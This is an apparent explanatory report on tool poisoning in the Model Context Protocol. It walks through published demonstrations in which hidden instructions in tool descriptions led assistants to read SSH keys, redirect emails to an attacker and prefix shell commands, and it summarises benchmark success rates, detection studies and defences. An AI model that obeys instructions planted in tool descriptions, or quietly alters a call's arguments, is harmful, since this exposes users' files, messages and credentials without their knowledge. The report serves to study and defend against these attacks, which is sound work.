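# Can a malicious tool description steer a language model when the tool is never called?

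## What does a language model read before it calls a tool?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can draft an email but not send it, and it has no access to today's weather or a company's database. Developers get around this by connecting models to tools, which are ordinary programs that search the web, edit files, query databases or send messages. To use a tool, the model writes a request, and other software runs the tool.

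Before a model can write such a request, it needs a list of the available tools, which comes from tool descriptions. A *tool description* gives a tool's name, what it does, how to use it, and notes on its parameters (the values the tool needs, such as the name of a town for a weather forecast). Outside companies and individual programmers write many of these descriptions, and some of them may be hostile. *Tool poisoning* means placing malicious instructions in a tool description. The claim at issue is that such a description can change what a model does even if the tool never runs, because the model reads the description before it calls any tool.

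Much of the research concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that applications use to get tools and their descriptions from outside servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in late 2024. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

An MCP *server* offers tools and may run on the user's computer or elsewhere. The *host* is the application the user works with, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It runs the model, assembles the text the model receives and passes on the model's requests. For each server, the host creates a *client*, which exchanges messages with that server. The model has no direct connection to clients or servers (*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, 2026), so everything it learns about a tool comes through the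 host.

### One request, step by step

The user of a hypothetical travel assistant has added two harmless servers, one from a weather service with a tool named `get_forecast` and one from a rail company with a tool named `train_times`. The user wants to know whether it will rain in Leeds on Saturday.

1. The host connects to the two servers. Older versions of MCP began with a formal handshake and kept a session open. The July 2026 revision dropped both, and each message now carries the details the server needs.
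2. The host asks each server for its tools with a message named `tools/list`. The server returns a name, a description and an input schema for every tool. The schema is a structured list of the tool's parameters, and each parameter can have a short description of its own.
3. The host places this material in the model's *context*, which is all the text a model receives before it produces its next output.
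4. The host adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the model.
5. The model produces either ordinary text for the user or a *tool call*, a written request that a named tool be run with given arguments. Here it writes a call to `get_forecast` with the arguments "Leeds" and "Saturday".
6. If the host accepts the call, it forwards it to the weather server in a `tools/call` message. The server runs the tool's code, which is the *execution*, and returns a forecast. The host adds the forecast to the context, and the model continues from step 5 until it has an answer.

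In this run `train_times` is an *uncalled tool*, meaning that its description was in the context but the model did not call it. The rail company's server supplied its tool list and then received nothing more. It may not need to supply the list each time. Anthropic documents an optional cache in Claude Code, its coding assistant, that reuses a tool list saved in an earlier session and contacts the server only when the model first calls one of its tools. With that cache on, a description can be in the context even if the host never contacts the server that supplied it during that session.

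The travel assistant's context might look like this when the model first reads it. The order follows the template in Anthropic's *Define tools*, which puts tool definitions before the developer's instructions.

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Who can see it, besides the model | When it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can use the tools below. Write each call in the following format." | The model's provider | The provider, and developers if the provider publishes it | When the host sends its request to the model |
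| `get_forecast`: "Returns the forecast for a town." `town`: "Name of the town." `day`: "Day of the week." | The weather service | The weather service and the host's developer; the user only if the host displays it | After `tools/list`, before any call |
| `train_times`: "Lists departures between two stations." `from`: "First station." `to`: "Last station." | The rail company | The rail company and the host's developer; the user only if the host displays it | After `tools/list`, before any call |
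| "You are a travel assistant. Keep answers short." | The host's developer | The developer; usually not the user | When the host sends its request to the model |
| "Will it rain in Leeds on Saturday?" | The user | The user and the host's developer | When the user asks |

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of text. Special markers and formats separate the parts, and providers train their models on those formats. Even so, a tool description written by a stranger can end up very close to the developer's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's interface inserts tool definitions into the system message, the part of the context that holds a developer's standing instructions. In 2024, Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* already described the definitions and the user's question as going to the model "in a single prompt".

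Uncalled tools are therefore meant to have some influence on the model. To choose `get_forecast`, the model has to compare the request with both descriptions, and the rail company's description affects the choice by fitting the request badly. The security question is whether a description can influence the model beyond this comparison.

A language model normally doesn't see the code behind a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that Claude never receives a tool's implementation, only its schema and any result it returns. If the weather tool returned random numbers, what the model reads before calling it would be the same. A coding assistant might be able to open the files of a server installed on the same machine, but the ordinary process doesn't provide them. In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace tool poisoning to this gap. They argue that tool design assumes descriptions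 are benign and match the code, and that the model has no means of checking.

Hosts do little to check tool descriptions before the model reads them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build hosts, copy descriptions into the context word for word and without validation. Claude Code is a partial exception. It excludes tools whose schemas break certain technical rules, and it sometimes adds a sentence to a description to explain a schema it has had to simplify, but both measures concern the form of the schema, not the meaning of the description. The security advice in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model, but it does not recommend the same for descriptions.

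### Loaded, selected, called, executed

People often say that a model "used" a tool, which blurs four events.

- **A description is loaded** when the host places it in the context. This happened to both tools in the example.
- **A tool is selected** when the model settles on it for the task. Selection leaves no record of its own. An observer infers it from the call that follows, or sometimes from the *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working towards its answer or action.
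- **A call is written** when the model outputs the tool's name and arguments. At this point nothing has happened outside the model's text.
- **Code is executed** when a server, or the host itself, runs the tool.

A model can read a tool's description without calling the tool, and it can write a call that never runs. OpenAI's interface has a setting, `allowed_tools`, that lets a developer limit the model to some of its tools while leaving the full list in place. (Keeping the list unchanged saves money because the provider can reuse earlier processing.) The model still receives the descriptions of the tools it cannot call. A written call may also fail to run because the user refuses it or its arguments are invalid.

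Hosts usually ask for the user's approval between the third event and the fourth, after the call has been produced but before the code runs. The MCP specification recommends that there always be a human "with the ability to deny tool invocations" and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Hosts vary in how they apply these recommendations. With some tools, the application can't pause for approval. When Claude uses Anthropic's own web search, for example, Anthropic's servers normally run the search before the developer's software receives the response.

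Users may also be asked earlier to approve the server as a whole. Claude Code, for example, will not connect to a server listed in a project's shared files until the user approves it. The user gives that approval before the host has fetched any descriptions from the server, and MCP allows a server to change its list of tools afterwards. Users are not ordinarily asked to approve loading or selection. If a user refuses a call, the tool does not run, but its description remains until someone removes the tool. For tools that users connect through their Claude accounts, Claude Code's controls for organisations let an administrator set a tool to "ask", which normally brings up a prompt at every call, or to "blocked", which filters the tool out before the model sees it.

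### Prompt injection before and after a call

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that a language model will process, so that the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, what its developer and user want. This is possible because the model receives both instructions and ordinary data as text in the same context.

Researchers call an attack indirect prompt injection when the malicious text comes from an outside source rather than the user. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for tool poisoning, treats tool poisoning as a special form of it. Earlier collections mostly covered malicious text in a tool's output, such as a hostile customer review that a shopping tool retrieves. The model reads such text only after it has called the tool and the code has run. But it reads a tool's description before any call, and may read it again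 later, since the host typically resends the tool definitions each time it returns a result to the model.

Whether a malicious instruction works seems to depend on where the model reads it. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions written for tool outputs and moved them into tool descriptions, where they almost never succeeded. They think this is because the instructions say what to do but not when to do it. A bare command in a list of tools gives the model no cue to act, whereas text in an output arrives in the middle of a task. Low success rates with text written for outputs are therefore weak evidence that descriptions are safe, and results from one position do not carry over to the other.

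This section treats parameter notes together with tool descriptions because the model receives both before any call. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* counts parameter notes as a separate route of attack because the model uses them when it fills in a tool's arguments. In the simplest setup, though, both are in the context from the start.

### Loading descriptions on demand

MCP standardises the exchange between client and server but leaves the contents of the model's context, including the number of tool descriptions, up to the host. In February 2026, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* still described existing implementations as putting full schemas into the context, where they compete for space with the user's input and the model's own reasoning. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that a typical set of five servers takes up about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces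 of words) before the model has done any work, and says that models get much worse at picking the right tool once there are more than 30 to 50.

Several hosts now hold descriptions back until the model searches for them. They differ in how much the model sees beforehand.

In Anthropic's API, a developer can mark a tool as deferred, which keeps its definition out of the context until a search finds it. A search returns the three to five closest matches, and the API expands each one into a full definition.

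Anthropic's *Tool search* describes the same method in the company's kit for building agents, which uses it by default. The model starts with a summary of the available tools, and the definitions it finds stay in the context until the kit condenses that part of the conversation. Some older models and some cloud services do not support the feature, so the kit loads all the tool definitions at the start in those cases.

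OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that when a developer defers a single function, the model still sees the function's name and description from the start, and mainly the parameter schema is held back. If the developer defers a whole MCP server, the model at first sees only the server's name and description. Developers have to turn deferral on in OpenAI's main interface, but its newer Agents API defers MCP tools automatically where the model supports it.

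GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, loads every tool up front when there are fewer than roughly 30, according to GitHub's *Tool search*. Above that number, it does not load MCP tools up front unless the user has exempted their server, and the model sees only that they exist and roughly what they are for. Models that do not support this feature get every tool up front, however many there are.

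A user with two or three small servers may therefore still have every description loaded from the first message. With large collections, on-demand loading reduces the number of conversations in which the model reads a given malicious description. But the model can still read descriptions of tools it never calls. If a search returns five tools and the task needs only one, the other four descriptions remain in the context. A tool's author can also influence whether its description loads, because these searches match the model's query against the tool's name and description. GitHub advises authors to use the words people would search for, and a malicious author can follow the same advice.

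## What does it mean to steer a model without running the tool?

The claim that a tool can steer a model without running took its present form in April 2025, when two security companies, Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits, published demonstrations against applications that use MCP. The demonstrations do not all support the same claim. In some, the model called the malicious tool. In others, it called a different tool instead, which ran that tool's code but not the attacker's.

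A related observation dates from 2023, when OpenAI let outside companies offer tools to ChatGPT users as "plugins". *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store that June and a few later ones. One of them, AMZPRO, helped users write product listings for Amazon, and its description contained an instruction to reply in English. The researchers enabled the plugin and asked in Urdu for a shoe listing. ChatGPT normally replied in the language of the question, but this time it answered in English without calling the plugin, and it continued in English for the rest of the session. The researchers caution that risks of this kind may come from bugs or poor practice as well as from malice. When they reported their plugin findings to OpenAI, the company replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform.

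### The addition tool

In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer describe two experiments with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Both used a fake tool for adding two numbers.

The file-theft experiment used an addition tool with an extra parameter, a free-text note that addition does not need. The tool description contained instructions to read two private files and put their contents in the note. One was Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often holds credentials for other services, and the other was an SSH key, which can give access to other computers. Further instructions were meant to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. The assistant read the files and passed their contents to the tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed only a simplified summary that left out the SSH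 key.

Here the model called the malicious tool, and the theft depended on that call because the note carried the files to the attacker. But the model had read the files before the call, and it needed only the description to do so. If the user had refused the addition call, the assistant would already have opened a private key, but the key would not have reached the attacker's server.

For the email experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with the addition tool. This time the addition tool's description contained the false claim that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to one address, which belonged to the attacker, with the real recipient named in the body. The assistant sent all emails there, even when the user had named someone else, and it mentioned the change only in the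 arguments of the call. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*, an attack in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. The researchers conclude that an attacker doesn't need the model to use the malicious tool.

They don't say how many times they tried the attack, so the experiment can't show how often it works. They also describe no run without the malicious server, but the result is still good evidence that the description caused the change, because the attacker's address was in the description and the user had not supplied it.

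*Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes a later Invariant Labs demonstration against a server that connects a user's WhatsApp account to an assistant. A separate malicious server offered a harmless-looking tool for a fact of the day, then replaced its description with one containing instructions to change the recipient whenever the model sent a WhatsApp message and to attach earlier messages. Again, the harmful call went to a legitimate tool. Cursor displayed that call for approval, but a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text off the edge of the screen.

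### Line jumping

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line*, from the same month, claims generally that MCP servers can manipulate a model "without ever being invoked". The company calls this *line jumping* because the attack acts before security checks are in place.

Its example is a tool that supposedly reports on the user's computer. The description contains the false claim that the computer runs an unusual operating system on which every command needs a particular prefix. The prefix is actually a command that opens the user's home directory to everyone with an account on the machine. The description also gives examples of user questions, with instructions for each. These tell the model to call the tool for some programming questions, and to apply the prefix rule for questions about free disk space or the machine's network address, even without calling the tool.

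Trail of Bits reports that the applications and models it tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed the prefix instruction when they used other MCP tools. It does not give the number of trials or state whether the model also called the workstation tool in those runs. The model may have done so, because the tool's description included a general instruction to consult it first. A strict test of an uncalled tool would have to exclude any run in which the model called it.

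The post then lists three further attacks, all worded as things an attacker could do:

- making the model copy any code the user shares and send it to the attacker
- making the model suggest code with subtle security flaws
- making the model suppress or mislabel security alerts.

Trail of Bits doesn't describe testing any of these. The first also needs another tool or program to send the code, since a model that only writes text can't send it anywhere itself.

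Later in April, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gave an example of a tool description that takes effect only when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then sends the whole conversation to the malicious tool. The description is in the context long before any call, but the theft happens through a call to the attacker's tool.

### Three readings of "without any tool execution"

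Taken literally, the phrase "without any tool execution" rules out the email attack, because the email tool ran. People use it for at least three different claims:

- **Changed call:** the model does not call the malicious tool, but it calls another tool differently or calls one it would otherwise have left alone.
- **Changed answer:** the model calls no tool, and only the text it writes for the user is different.
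- **Changed processing:** the model's internal computation is different, but its output is not.

| Demonstration | Did the model call the malicious tool? | What changed | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMZPRO (Iqbal and colleagues) | No | Language of the replies | Changed answer, with a tool not known to be malicious |
| File theft (Invariant Labs) | Yes | The assistant read private files and passed them on | Changed call, for the file reading only |
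| Email (Invariant Labs) | No | Recipient of the emails | Changed call |
| WhatsApp (Invariant Labs, described by Willison) | The redirection did not require it | Recipient and contents of the message | Changed call |
| Command prefix (Trail of Bits) | Not reported | Commands sent through other tools | Changed call, if the workstation tool stayed uncalled |
| Conversation theft (Trail of Bits) | Yes | The conversation went to the attacker's tool | None |
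| Flawed code and suppressed alerts (Trail of Bits) | No test | Nothing observed | Changed answer, if someone demonstrated it |

### Evidence for a changed call

To show that a malicious description changed a call, a researcher needs a record of every tool call with its full arguments. The record must contain no call to the malicious tool and at least one call to another tool that departs from what the user asked for. Because models sometimes make odd calls for unrelated reasons, the researcher also needs a *matched control*, the same trial with only the malicious tool or its description removed or replaced.

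*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting tool poisoning, distinguishes two patterns. In one, the model calls a tool unrelated to the request, such as reading a private key when the user asked for a new directory. In the other, the model calls the right tool with malicious arguments, as in the email experiment. A list of the tools called would expose the file read but not the email attack, because the user asked for an email and the model called the email tool. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about defences that check only the names or order of calls.

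The description has steered the model once the model writes the changed call, even if the call never runs. For example, the user might notice the wrong address and refuse the email, which would prevent any harm.

Researchers also differ on which calls they count. The MindGuard paper counts an attack as successful only when it produces a harmful call to a legitimate tool, and excludes direct calls to the poisoned tool as invalid. By that standard, Invariant Labs' file reading would count, but the delivery of the files would not. One measure in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) rises as the model shifts towards selecting the malicious tool itself. Success rates are therefore evidence about uncalled tools only where the researchers separated calls to legitimate tools from calls to the malicious one.

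### Evidence for a changed answer

Testing for this kind of steering requires runs in which the model calls no tools at all, and a comparison of its answers to the same requests with and without the description. A model's wording varies from run to run, so two different answers are weak evidence that the description had an effect. It helps to choose a feature to measure beforehand, such as the language of the reply or the presence of a known flaw in a piece of code, and to repeat each condition several times.

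AMZPRO passes a simple version of this test, since the language of a reply is easy to check and ChatGPT behaved differently without the plugin. However, this evidence is limited to one plugin with a mild instruction on a 2023 system. Later experiments tested for more harmful changes in written answers.

An answer can also have effects outside the conversation even when no tool runs. One of the real attacks that Chang and colleagues classify began with malicious instructions in a spreadsheet. A command-line program with a built-in model read the spreadsheet, and the model wrote an answer containing a control sequence with data from other rows. The Terminal program on the user's Mac interpreted the sequence and sent the data out in a network request, so the model needed no tool call to send it. These instructions came from a spreadsheet, but Terminal would handle the sequence the same way if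 the model had read them in a tool description.

A missing call is harder to classify. Suppose a description leads a coding assistant to skip a security scan. Chang and colleagues count removing an action as a change to the model's actions, so the skipped scan would be a changed call. But in the log it would look like an ordinary answer that needed no tools. The change could be detected only by comparing that log with the matched control, in which the assistant runs the scan.

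### Evidence for changed processing

If steering a model only means changing its internal values, even when the output stays the same, then any tool description steers it. The model computes those values from its context, so adding even a harmless description of a weather tool changes some of them. The claim is interesting only if the change is specific to malicious text. Testing this requires access to the model's internals, a comparison with harmless text of similar form, and a check that the output stayed the same.

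Most of the relevant research concerns injections outside tool descriptions. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared models' internal values before and after they read a retrieved document. A simple classifier could use the difference alone to detect almost perfectly whether the document contained an injected instruction. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied tool results in eight open models. They trained classifiers to detect whether the latest result contained an attack, regardless of whether the model obeyed it, using the model's internal state before it began its response. The classifiers scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks and tasks absent from their training data. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random case with an attack above a random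 case without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) separated injections that worked from injections that failed. It tested two open models, one Qwen and one Gemma, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls each, and compared several detection methods, two of which gave opposite patterns.

| Method | What it looks for | Failed attacks (Qwen / Gemma) | Successful attacks (Qwen / Gemma) |
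|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs that an injection is present | 0.898 / 0.980 | 0.637 / 0.821 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.691 / 0.636 | 0.949 / 0.887 |

A model can therefore carry a clear trace of an instruction it does not follow, and this trace differs from the one left when it obeys. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a similar separation for malicious instructions in a user's own message. In its main test model, early layers already distinguished attacks from ordinary questions, but interventions before the 19th layer hardly ever changed whether the model complied.

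These results almost meet the changed-processing reading. Gupta and Tembey count an attack as failed if the response does not materially follow the injection, even if it quotes the injection, warns about it or refuses it. The output may well have changed in those cases.

The MindGuard paper provides the best evidence in this group for tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues collected trials in which a poisoned description was in the context but the model's call stayed normal. They then measured attention, or how heavily the model weights earlier text, from the call to each description. The call had a strong link to the uncalled tool's description when an attack worked, but a negligible one when the call stayed normal.

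In all seven model configurations, their detector separated successful attacks from clean conversations better than it separated them from conversations with an ineffective poisoned description. For Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the scores were 0.971 and 0.908. This may mean that even ineffective descriptions attract some attention, but the clean conversations came from a different dataset, which could explain the gap just as well.

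A model whose output never changes has not been steered in the ordinary sense of the word. A definition that also counts changes in the model's internal signals is more useful for dormant instructions, such as Trail of Bits' description that waits for a phrase. A test in which nobody types the phrase would find normal output, although the same description could cause a theft once someone does. None of these experiments tested whether internal signals reveal such a description while it is dormant.

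### Is this only prompt injection under a new name?

A week after Invariant Labs' first report, Willison argued that these weaknesses arise whenever a model has tools and may read untrusted text, so they are not inherent to MCP. The WhatsApp server would be at risk even with no malicious server installed, because a stranger could send the user a message telling the model to forward all the user's other messages.

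About the mechanism, this is right, and Invariant Labs' own report classes tool poisoning as indirect prompt injection.

Defences that work against other prompt injections may not work against malicious tool descriptions. Chang and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a family of attacks, and that a low attack success rate on one set of tests is weak evidence that a system will resist attacks with other properties. They list nine properties that affect which defences apply, including whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the text, and whether the instruction waits for a condition. Tool descriptions often come from a source the system trusts and are hidden from the user. They also differ from the text in a web page or an email in their timing, how long they last, and how they relate to the user's approval.

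Timing matters because some proposed defences have the model plan its actions before it reads outside data, on the assumption that the planning material is safe. Wang and colleagues point out in the MindGuard paper that a poisoned description makes this assumption false, because the model uses the description to plan. Jamshidi and colleagues argue that existing defences focus on prompts and neglect tool descriptions. The early timing also has a disadvantage for the attacker, who has to write the instruction without knowing what the user will ask.

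A tool's description can also be sent to the model with every request. A web page affects the conversations in which the model reads it, but a malicious tool could collect weeks or months of conversations while it remains installed, Trail of Bits warns. The tool's owner can rewrite the description during that time, and according to Willison, some applications showed users the original description but did not tell them about changes.

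Malicious instructions from other sources can also persist. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an ordinary-looking document led the assistant to save a malicious instruction in its memory, where it influenced later conversations. That attack depended on the model storing the instruction, whereas the host reloads a tool description whether or not the model stores anything.

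The difference matters most in practice for approval, because MCP's safeguards centre on calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that a tool's annotations, such as a label marking it as read-only or destructive, can help an application decide whether to ask the user before a call. Those labels describe the tool that the model is about to call. In the email attack, the model called the trusted email tool, and the addition tool never came up for approval.

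Trail of Bits concludes that line jumping can completely bypass this layer of protection. This holds for changed answers, since there is no call to approve. It is too strong for changed calls, because a user who sees the full arguments has a chance to notice the wrong address. Cursor's failure to display them properly was a fault in its interface.

Trail of Bits' own remedy, introduced in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), is a program that sits between the host and a server. It withholds the server's tool descriptions until the user has reviewed them, and it blocks any new or altered tool until the user approves the change. Trail of Bits concedes that frequent updates may tire users until they miss signs of an attack. Reviewing descriptions also wouldn't stop Willison's hostile WhatsApp message, which arrives in a tool's output, so the program has a separate, optional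 scanner for that.

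## How often does an uncalled malicious tool change the use of other tools?

The 2025 demonstrations showed that one tool's description can change how a model uses another tool. Measuring how often this happens requires many trials and scoring that separates calls to legitimate tools from calls to the malicious one. MCPTox comes closest to meeting these requirements. In its tests, models available in 2025 used a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious act in a little over a third of trials. In a July 2026 experiment with newer models, attack success rates ranged from under 1% to almost 50%, depending on the model, but about half of the successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools.

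### The MCPTox tests

Wang and colleagues took 45 working MCP servers, with 353 real tools in total, and designed attacks for each server. Each of their 1,348 test cases pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 draft cases from examples, then checked by hand that one of the server's own tools could carry out the malicious act.

In each trial, the model received the descriptions of all the server's legitimate tools, the description of the poisoned tool and the user's request, as if the user had connected a trusted server and a malicious one. The researchers recorded the tool calls the model wrote and counted a success only if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious act. They counted a failure if the model ignored the malicious text, refused, or called the poisoned tool itself. The attack success rate is the number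 of successes divided by the number of valid outputs.

The researchers tested 16 models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family that they ran both with and without reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%), followed by DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (70.2%). It was lowest for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without reasoning (5.1%).

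These averages include two variants in which the malicious text opened with an emphatic phrase borrowed from older prompt injections. The two phrases raised the average by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them lowered the success rate of attacks that change a tool's arguments from 47.7% to 6.4%.

MCPTox contains three types of attack:

- In *parameter tampering*, the user asks for something a legitimate tool does, such as sending an email. The description of an unrelated tool contains a rule that changes one of the arguments, such as the recipient. These attacks succeeded in 46.7% of trials.
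- In *function hijacking with an explicit trigger*, the user asks for something the poisoned tool supposedly does, such as telling the time. Its description demands that the model first use a different tool for something harmful, such as reading a private key. The paper reports a success rate of 36.7%.
- In *function hijacking with an implicit trigger*, the poisoned tool poses as a background process that the user never asks for. Its description demands a harmful step before some common kind of action, such as creating a file. These attacks succeeded in 26.7% of trials.

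The figure for explicit triggers may be too high, since a simple average of the paper's results for each model is about 31%. The order of the three types is the same with either figure.

Parameter tampering also provides the best evidence about uncalled tools. The user has no reason to want the poisoned tool, and the model calls the tool the user did want, but with one wrong argument. With an explicit trigger, the user's request needs the poisoned tool, so a model that reads the private key may be about to call that tool. The description has already affected the model by then, but the model might call the poisoned tool in a longer run.

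### What the success rate leaves out

Models hardly ever recognised these attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious text and continued with the user's request.

In 18.9% of the failures, however, the model called the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues count these as failures because calling an unfamiliar tool is less stealthy than calling a trusted one, and because a host is more likely to restrict a new tool. This scoring makes sense for measuring how well an attacker can work through other tools, but it understates how often the description influenced the model. If the same share held across all 20 settings, the model called the poisoned tool in roughly another 12% of valid trials.

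Not all of those calls are signs of manipulation. When the user asks for the time and the poisoned tool is described as providing it, a model may call the tool because it fits the request. In implicit-trigger and parameter-tampering attacks, a call to the poisoned tool is stronger evidence of manipulation, since the user asked for something else. The paper doesn't break down the 18.9% by attack type.

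The researchers also report no matched controls. This matters little in most cases, because a model has no obvious reason to read a private key when the user wants a new file. It would matter more for an attack whose effect looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date.

The recorded calls show what the model wrote, which is enough for the question of steering, but not whether any harm followed.

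### Malicious text that had no effect

A malicious instruction can be in a model's context and still have almost no effect. This happened when MCPTox took instructions from InjecAgent, an older set of prompt injection tests, moved them from tool outputs into tool descriptions, and tried them on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Attack text placed in the tool description | Success rate with reasoning | Success rate without reasoning |
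|---|---|---|
| Written for MCPTox | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| Borrowed from InjecAgent | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The model received a malicious description in all of these trials, but whether the description changed the use of other tools depended on its content. Unlike the borrowed commands, the MCPTox descriptions include a cue to act and a plausible reason for acting.

The comparison shows that wording can move the success rate from almost nothing to over 40%, but it covers only one model and can't show how much each of these two features contributes. The two sets of attacks also differ in other ways, such as the tailoring of the MCPTox cases to the tools on each server. The 36.5% figure partly reflects how well the researchers wrote their attacks, so a less skilled attacker would do worse, and one who refined the text against a particular model might do better.

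### Reasoning and model size

Qwen3 models can work through a problem in writing before they act. Users can switch this reasoning on or off, so Wang and colleagues could run the same model on the same cases in both modes.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% | 27.8 |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% | 22.0 |
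| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% | 34.8 |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% | 33.4 |

Reasoning made all four models much easier to attack. The paper reports an average increase of 27.8%, but that is the figure for the smallest model. The average across the four is 29.5 percentage points.

The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a paper on defences for language model agents, repeats the finding and suggests that how much a given kind of text influences a model depends on the model. The Qwen3 results support the conclusion for reasoning, but much less clearly for size. In both modes, the 14-billion-parameter model was harder to attack than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model was harder than the 32-billion one.

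### Shadowing in real applications

MCPTox used a basic software pipeline instead of the applications people work with, which add their own instructions, built-in tools and approval screens. Li and Gao (2026) tested four such applications in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*: the coding assistants Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. They ran the three coding assistants with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Desktop with only Claude Sonnet 4.

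Their shadowing test closely follows Invariant Labs' email attack, with an addition tool whose description misstates the recipient of every email.

The attack worked in most combinations of coding assistant and model. The researchers mention one failure, with GPT-4o in Windsurf. When the attack worked, the model replaced the email's recipient with the attacker's address, and the application sent the email without checking. The addition tool never ran. By default, every application except Cline showed only a short summary of the call, so a user would see that the email had been sent but not to which address.

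Claude Desktop was the only application that seemed to check the arguments. It sometimes blocked the email and showed a message about its usage policy, but at other times it showed the message and sent the email anyway.

Five runs per combination are too few to establish a success rate, and Li and Gao say the results are only evidence that the attack is feasible. But the results do show that the effect still occurs in finished products.

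The same researchers also tested direct poisoning, with an addition tool like the one in Invariant Labs' file-theft attack. GPT-4o often ignored the malicious instructions. When the attacks used the application's built-in file tools, they succeeded against GPT-4o in one of five runs in Windsurf, two in Cline and four in Cursor. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run of that test. According to its displayed reasoning, Gemini noticed that the instructions were abnormal but decided it was better to proceed.

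GPT-4o was therefore easier to trick into changing an email's recipient than into reading a private file and passing it on. Five runs are too few to be confident about the size of the difference, but it fits the MCPTox results, in which parameter tampering was the most successful type of attack.

### Subtle changes in wording

The malicious descriptions in MCPTox contain explicit instructions. Jamshidi and colleagues tested descriptions that contain no explicit instructions and differ from harmless ones by a few words. For example, the description of a tool for searching project documents might also recommend giving priority to information about employees. The tests simulated an office assistant with six tools, including email, a calendar and a file reader. The researchers tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 with eight prompting methods in more than 1,800 runs.

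Without defences, up to 36% of trials ended in an unsafe tool call. Altering about three tokens of a description led models to select the malicious tool 19% of the time, and altering about eleven raised this to 34%. Descriptions tuned to one model kept 61% to 77% of their effect on the other models, so an attacker would not need to know which model the victim uses.

The researchers then added three defences, separately and together:

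| Defence | Unsafe calls | Harmless calls wrongly blocked | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 7% | 4.79 seconds |
| A second language model checks descriptions before they enter the context | 22% | 19% | 5.91 seconds |
| Digital signatures reveal changes made after approval | 29% | 9% | 5.12 seconds |
| Simple rules block risky patterns while the assistant is running | 27% | 14% | 5.51 seconds |
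| Full set of defences | 15% | 22% | 6.53 seconds |

Of the defences, the second language model helped most. Signatures don't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. All the defences together more than halved the number of unsafe calls, but they also blocked more than one in five harmless calls. In a related comparison, the assistant completed 93.5% of its tasks without the defences and 78.4% with them.

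The system blocked some types of attack more often than others. In a *rug pull* attack, the tool's owner changes a harmless description after the user has approved it.

| Type of attack | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tool poisoning | 60% | 49% | 42% |
| Rug pull | 73% | 64% | 59% |
| Shadowing | 85% | 97% | 75% |

Shadowing was the easiest attack to stop on all three models. In MCPTox, changing another tool's arguments worked best, but the two experiments measured different things. To test shadowing, Jamshidi and colleagues put malicious and harmless descriptions in the same context and looked for a bias in which tool the model selected. One of their main measures of attack success is the share of trials in which the model calls the malicious tool, whereas MCPTox counts that call as a failure.

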